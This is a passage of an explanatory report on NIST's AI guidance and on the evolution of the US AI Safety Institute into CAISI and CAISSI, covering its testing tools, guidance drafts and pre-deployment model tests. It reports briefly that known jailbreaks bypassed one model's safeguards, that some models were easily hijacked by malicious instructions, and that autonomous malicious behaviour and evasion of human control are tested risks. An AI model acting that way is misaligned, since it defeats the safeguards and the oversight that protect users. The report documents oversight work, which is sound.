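Dioptra is free, open-source software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks. A user chooses a model, a dataset and an attack, such as slightly altered inputs or corrupted training data, and measures how far the model's performance falls. NIST had released an earlier version in 2022. The Profile recommends Dioptra in action MS-2.3-004 and tags that action with seven risks, including confabulation, privacy and weapons information. But the action includes no instructions for testing any of them, and those risks involve more than robustness against attack.

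NIST GenAI, launched with the April drafts, tested AI generators against detectors. In the first text challenge, some teams submitted systems that summarized news documents, and others submitted systems that tried to tell those summaries from human ones. The program measured both how convincingly AI could imitate human writing and how reliably software could detect the imitation. Detection was useful for the order's work on synthetic content, but a summary that passed as human could still be inaccurate.

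Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), announced on May 28, tested whole applications and their effects on users. Its pilot had three levels. Model testing checked whether an application did what its developers said it could. In red-teaming, testers tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it under conditions closer to ordinary life. The pilot's scenarios were harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. One required an application to discuss television shows without revealing spoilers, to test whether it could protect restricted information. The others involved meal planning and travel directions.

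ARIA addressed a concern NIST had raised in the Profile that laboratory tests may not predict what happens once people start using a system. A chatbot might pass a fixed set of questions but fail when users phrase them differently or trust its answers too much. NIST later reported on the ARIA pilot in AI 700-2 and on the NIST GenAI pilot in AI 700-1. It has continued this kind of work under other names, including an AI Technology Evaluation program that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which developers cannot easily train on in advance (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

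### Support for agencies and the Resource Center

NIST does not appear to have published anything specifically to help agencies apply M-24-10's minimum practices, although section 10.1(d)(i) required it to do so by June 26, 2024. NIST left the task out of its list of duties under the order, and the October status sheet lists no product for it. NIST may have considered its general guidance sufficient. Agencies could use the AI RMF, and the Profile for generative tools.

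That would still have left a gap. Many of the systems covered by M-24-10 were predictive models, such as risk scores, and much of the Profile does not apply to them. Agencies also often asked OMB for more time to arrange independent evaluations. NIST advises in action GV-3.2-001 having a policy on these evaluations and matching their rigor to the risk, but does not explain how a small agency should find an evaluator or what the evaluator should check.

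The AIRC did not fill this gap either. In 2024 it worked mainly as a reference library, and NIST planned to add generative AI terms to its glossary. The Profile directs readers to the site for NIST's other AI publications. NIST had promised use cases at the launch, and by about January 2025 the site had a page of them showing how other organizations applied the framework (NIST, 2025). The crosswalks and the roadmap for future work were on NIST's main website rather than the AIRC.

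### Weaknesses of the guidance and evidence of its use

The Profile's length makes it hard for small organizations to use. Even after the cuts, a two-person software firm would face 212 actions with no indication of which to do first. NIST argues that the right choice depends on the organization, since a company that trains models needs different actions from one that buys them, and each should focus on where harm is most likely and most severe. This is a good reason not to publish a single ranking, but it does not explain why NIST offered no shorter starting list for common cases, such as a business using a purchased chatbot.

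The voluntary approach has a firmer basis, since Congress had asked for it. It also suited the way NIST worked. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page on the AIRC credits more than 240 organizations with contributing to the framework over 18 months. So many groups can agree more easily on general outcomes than on numerical limits. But an organization can adopt the Profile's language, skip the expensive tests and still say it follows NIST guidance.

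NIST preferred established evidence, so its guidance was incremental, and some of it aged quickly. In 2024 NIST cited research finding that language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine. It prudently advised continued monitoring, since the finding applied only to the models of that time. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from AI.

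There is some evidence that people use these documents. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives the Profile some legal weight. A company accused of violating the act has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with the latest Profile or another recognized framework. The AIRC's use cases also show that some organizations apply the AI RMF. This evidence doesn't show how many organizations carry out the suggested tests, or whether doing so makes their systems less harmful.

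### Revision and relabeling since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary*, an AIRC page with the framework's opening text, still described the revision as in progress. The page kept the original 2023 wording below that notice, including the statement that responsible AI should be "equitable and accountable". NIST does not appear to have published a revised version by early December 2026.

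The instruction names the AI RMF but not the Generative AI Profile. If NIST also applied it to the Profile, the edits could be extensive, because about a third of the Profile's actions carry the information integrity tag. NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the framework, releasing a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure on April 7, 2026, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on its main website.

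Finding these documents became harder after September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies do not have to rewrite historical documents. At NASA, an introduction to AI by Friesen (2024) now has the title *What is Super Intelligence?*

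The day after the order, NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. New publications are less consistent in their naming. NIST's November draft on uplift uses "CAISSI" for the center that succeeded its AI Safety Institute. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft of November 9, updates NIST's taxonomy of attacks under the number SP 2400-102, and NIST now calls the earlier AI 100-2 series "historical". NIST does not appear to have renumbered the Generative AI Profile, so readers can still look for it as AI 600-1, but a future edition might have a different number and refer to "SI".

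## The US AI Safety Institute and its place inside NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced AISI in Britain on November 1, 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety and two days after Biden signed the order. The order does not mention the institute. Section 4.3 creates a body with a similar name, the AI Safety and Security Board, but its role was to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security.

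The Department of Commerce placed AISI inside NIST to carry out part of the work the order had assigned to NIST. Neither the order nor a statute established the institute, so the order's revocation in January 2025 did not abolish it. But a new Secretary of Commerce could change its name and mission with an announcement.

### How NIST divided the work

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory kept the AI RMF, its profiles and the AIRC. AISI took on the most capable general-purpose models, including methods for testing them and ways people might misuse them. The laboratory's guidance was for any organization using any kind of AI, whereas AISI dealt mainly with the few companies that built the largest models.

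AISI and the rest of NIST overlapped in staff and subject. Elham Tabassi, who had led the creation of the AI RMF, became AISI's chief technology officer in February 2024, under Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser whom Commerce chose as director. Both sides worked on red-teaming. AISI wrote guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models, while other NIST staff developed Dioptra and ran the ARIA tests. The administration did not always separate their work, and an October 2024 White House summary credits AISI and NIST jointly with the frameworks on generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

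AISI also ran a consortium, which Commerce launched on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members. It later grew to about 280, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups and local governments. Members signed cooperative research agreements, which let a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with outside organizations but not pay them. The topics of the consortium's five working groups closely followed Executive Order 14110.

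| Working group | Related task in the order |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Companion to the AI RMF, section 4.1(a)(i) |
| Synthetic content | Report on labeling and detection, section 4.5(a) |
| Capability evaluations | Evaluation initiative and test environments, section 4.1(a) |
| Red-teaming | Red-teaming guidelines, section 4.1(a)(ii) |
| Safety and security | Guidelines on managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models, section 4.1(a)(ii) |

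The consortium probably had little influence on the first documents. NIST released its four April drafts less than three months after the consortium launched, and the older Public Working Group had already shaped the Generative AI Profile. The consortium gave NIST regular access to people who build large models, though some of them worked for companies whose products AISI would soon test.

### Guidance on deliberate misuse

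AISI's first guidance document was AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft dated July 26, 2024. The table applies its seven objectives to an imaginary company that plans to train a large model with strong knowledge of biology.

| Objective | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse risk | Before training, estimate from smaller models whether the new one could help someone make a pathogen |
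| Plan how to manage the risk | Decide in advance what level of risk would stop development or release |
| Manage the risk of theft | Protect the model weights before the model becomes dangerous enough to be worth stealing |
| Measure the risk | Test whether novices with the model do better at relevant tasks than novices without it |
| Manage the risk before deployment | Add safeguards, try to break them, and delay release if they fail |
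| Respond to misuse after deployment | Watch for suspicious use and block the people responsible |
| Be transparent about the risk | Publish the methods and results, leaving out details that would help an attacker |

An organization using the AI RMF starts with its own system and works out who could be harmed and how, including by accident. Under AI 800-1, a developer instead starts with a person who wants to do harm, asks what that person lacks, and tests whether the model would provide it. This work also begins earlier than under the AI RMF, before the model exists. Under both documents, the organization chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

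AISI received more than 70 responses. The hardest subject was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the draft's recommendations suited companies that keep a model on their own servers, where they can monitor users and withdraw access. A developer that publishes its weights can't do either, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies. Supporters of open models wanted AISI to judge them by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. This is a fair test of a single release, but a series of releases could each pass it by adding a little risk and together add a lot. The opposing argument is that a developer can't recall published weights, so it should leave a wider margin for error.

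In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict their release for the time being.

AISI published a second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. It gave marginal risk more prominence and adapted the recommendations so that developers of open models could use them. It also covered other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host models or build products on them, and added appendices on evaluation methods, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse. These changes addressed many of the comments, but the document does not appear to have become final. The White House had already listed the guidance among the order's achievements in October 2024, in a summary that also said agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule.

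### Tests of unreleased models

On August 29, 2024, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to access their major new models before and after release and to work with them on research into risks and safeguards. The agreements were voluntary, unlike the order's reporting requirement, and AISI had no power to delay a release.

AISI ran its first two pre-deployment tests jointly with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, which included sets of questions and practical tasks that the model attempted with software tools. They compared the scores with those of similar models already on the market to see what each new model added.

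The institutes tested both models on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Claude performed at about the level of the comparison models on many tasks and somewhat better on software. OpenAI's o1 was also broadly comparable, but it solved several cryptography challenges that none of the others could. AISI's testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The most worrying result was that most of these worked against Claude's built-in safeguards. The institutes had limited time and described their findings as preliminary. A low score could mean that the model lacked an ability or that the testers had not found the best way to bring it out.

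Biden gave this work a firmer basis in a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, which the White House called a "formal charter" for AISI. The memorandum made AISI the government's primary contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, AISI was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act maliciously on its own. The last risk is close to that of a model evading human control, which NIST had left out of the Generative AI Profile. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. AISI also had to issue guidance for developers, which the second draft of AI 800-1 partly provided. In November, AISI set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies to share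 expertise and test methods.

A companion document, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), covers agencies' own use of AI in national security systems, which M-24-10 had left out. It borrows much of M-24-10's approach, such as impact assessments and realistic testing, but also bans some uses outright, which OMB had declined to do. For example, agencies may not infer a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff.

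### Money, staff and buildings

Congress gave NIST $1.46 billion for fiscal year 2024, about 10% less than the year before, even though Executive Order 14110 had just added to its work. Up to $10 million of this, less than 1%, was for establishing AISI. The British government had started its equivalent body with £100 million. Biden asked for about $50 million for AISI and related work for fiscal year 2025, but Congress never passed a regular budget for that year and mostly extended existing funding.

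NIST has about 3,400 employees, most of whom work on subjects other than AI. AISI had to recruit specialists who could earn far more at the companies it tested. In April 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers.

A 2023 National Academies review found that more than 60% of NIST's facilities fell short of federal standards for acceptable buildings. In March 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that black mold had driven some employees from their offices and that researchers sometimes slept in their laboratories to protect experiments from power cuts. Testing language models depends less on buildings than precision measurement does, because most of the work runs on rented computers. AISI's greater difficulty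 was competing with building repairs for money in a shrinking budget.

### Two disputes over the institute's role

In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director about AISI's plans to fund outside research. They objected that NIST had not announced an open competition. They also thought some AI safety research was of doubtful quality because it relied too much on its own community's findings and too little on outside criticism. *Politico* reported that one expected partner was the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risks.

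NIST replied that it had made no awards and was considering a competitive process. RAND defended its research as rigorous and independent. AISI also had a practical reason to approach such groups, since few researchers outside the AI companies had experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. But that was an argument for choosing them after an open competition, which they would have had a good chance of winning. The committee's objection to the procedure was stronger than its general criticism of the field.

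Critics also questioned whether safety testing belonged in a neutral standards body. They worried that AISI would have to decide which speculative dangers deserved attention, and that these decisions would draw NIST into politics. *VentureBeat*, citing anonymous sources, reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff opposed Christiano's expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophe. They feared the appointment would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. His supporters could point to a technical record that few candidates matched.

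Supporters of placing AISI at NIST argued that evaluating AI is a measurement problem and that companies would share unreleased models more readily with an agency that could not punish them. More than 60 companies and other organizations, including several leading AI developers, urged Congress in October 2024 to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Bills to do so did not pass before the session ended.

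The first joint tests are evidence for the supporters' view. The institutes reported scores, comparisons and limitations, but did not declare either model safe or tell the companies whether to release it. They still had to use judgment in choosing what to measure, as NIST does in much of its other work.

### From safety institute to CAISI

AISI's position weakened soon after Trump took office. Kelly left in February 2025, and the administration left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name in that headline came from an early plan, and a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It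 remained within NIST.

Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, although AISI had never regulated anyone. A week earlier, in remarks reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described a place where companies could ask whether a model was safe, adding, "we're not going to regulate it." This reasonably describes what AISI already did. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also saw the core mission as continuing under a new name.

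CAISI kept much of AISI's mission, including the voluntary agreements, unclassified tests, work on guidelines and coordination with security agencies. It was also to be industry's primary point of contact in the government, as AISI had been under Biden's memorandum. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits autonomous malicious behavior, which had been a concern in the memorandum. The mission statement mentions covert malicious behavior only as a possible danger of adversaries' systems.

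CAISI also gained duties that are harder to reconcile with neutrality. It compares American AI with that of foreign adversaries, looks for foreign influence in the adversaries' models, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed the best American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Such findings can be accurate, but foreign governments have more reason to doubt an evaluator that also promotes its own country's industry.

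### The center in late 2026

NIST now calls the body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name probably comes from Trump's September order to replace the term "AI". The center's mission is almost unchanged from June 2025. Under the earlier version, as quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, the center was to work with the Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards. The current version refers only to "NIST staff".

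The testing program has grown. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions. According to NIST's list of announcements, the center has evaluated more Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and continued joint work with the UK institute. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, provides for evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to agencies. This could give agencies some of the help with independent evaluation that they lacked in 2024, though only for models on that platform.

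Its guidance has moved from managing misuse toward measurement techniques. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents, and later documents cover evaluation statistics and how to monitor systems after deployment. The November draft on uplift, open for comments until February 22, 2027, addresses a measurement problem that AI 800-1 had left to developers.

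AISI's old consortium also dropped "safety" from its name. The National (2026) reported that it had become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, that its goals now include innovation and adoption, and that it has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

The center's influence over wider policy is less clear. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its duties include reaching out to AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Companies may therefore now have two official contacts.

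Frequent changes of leadership have not helped. Collin Burns left the director's post in under a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026), and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. A department official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, whose confirmation as director of NIST had been announced two weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but appear not to have done so by early December.
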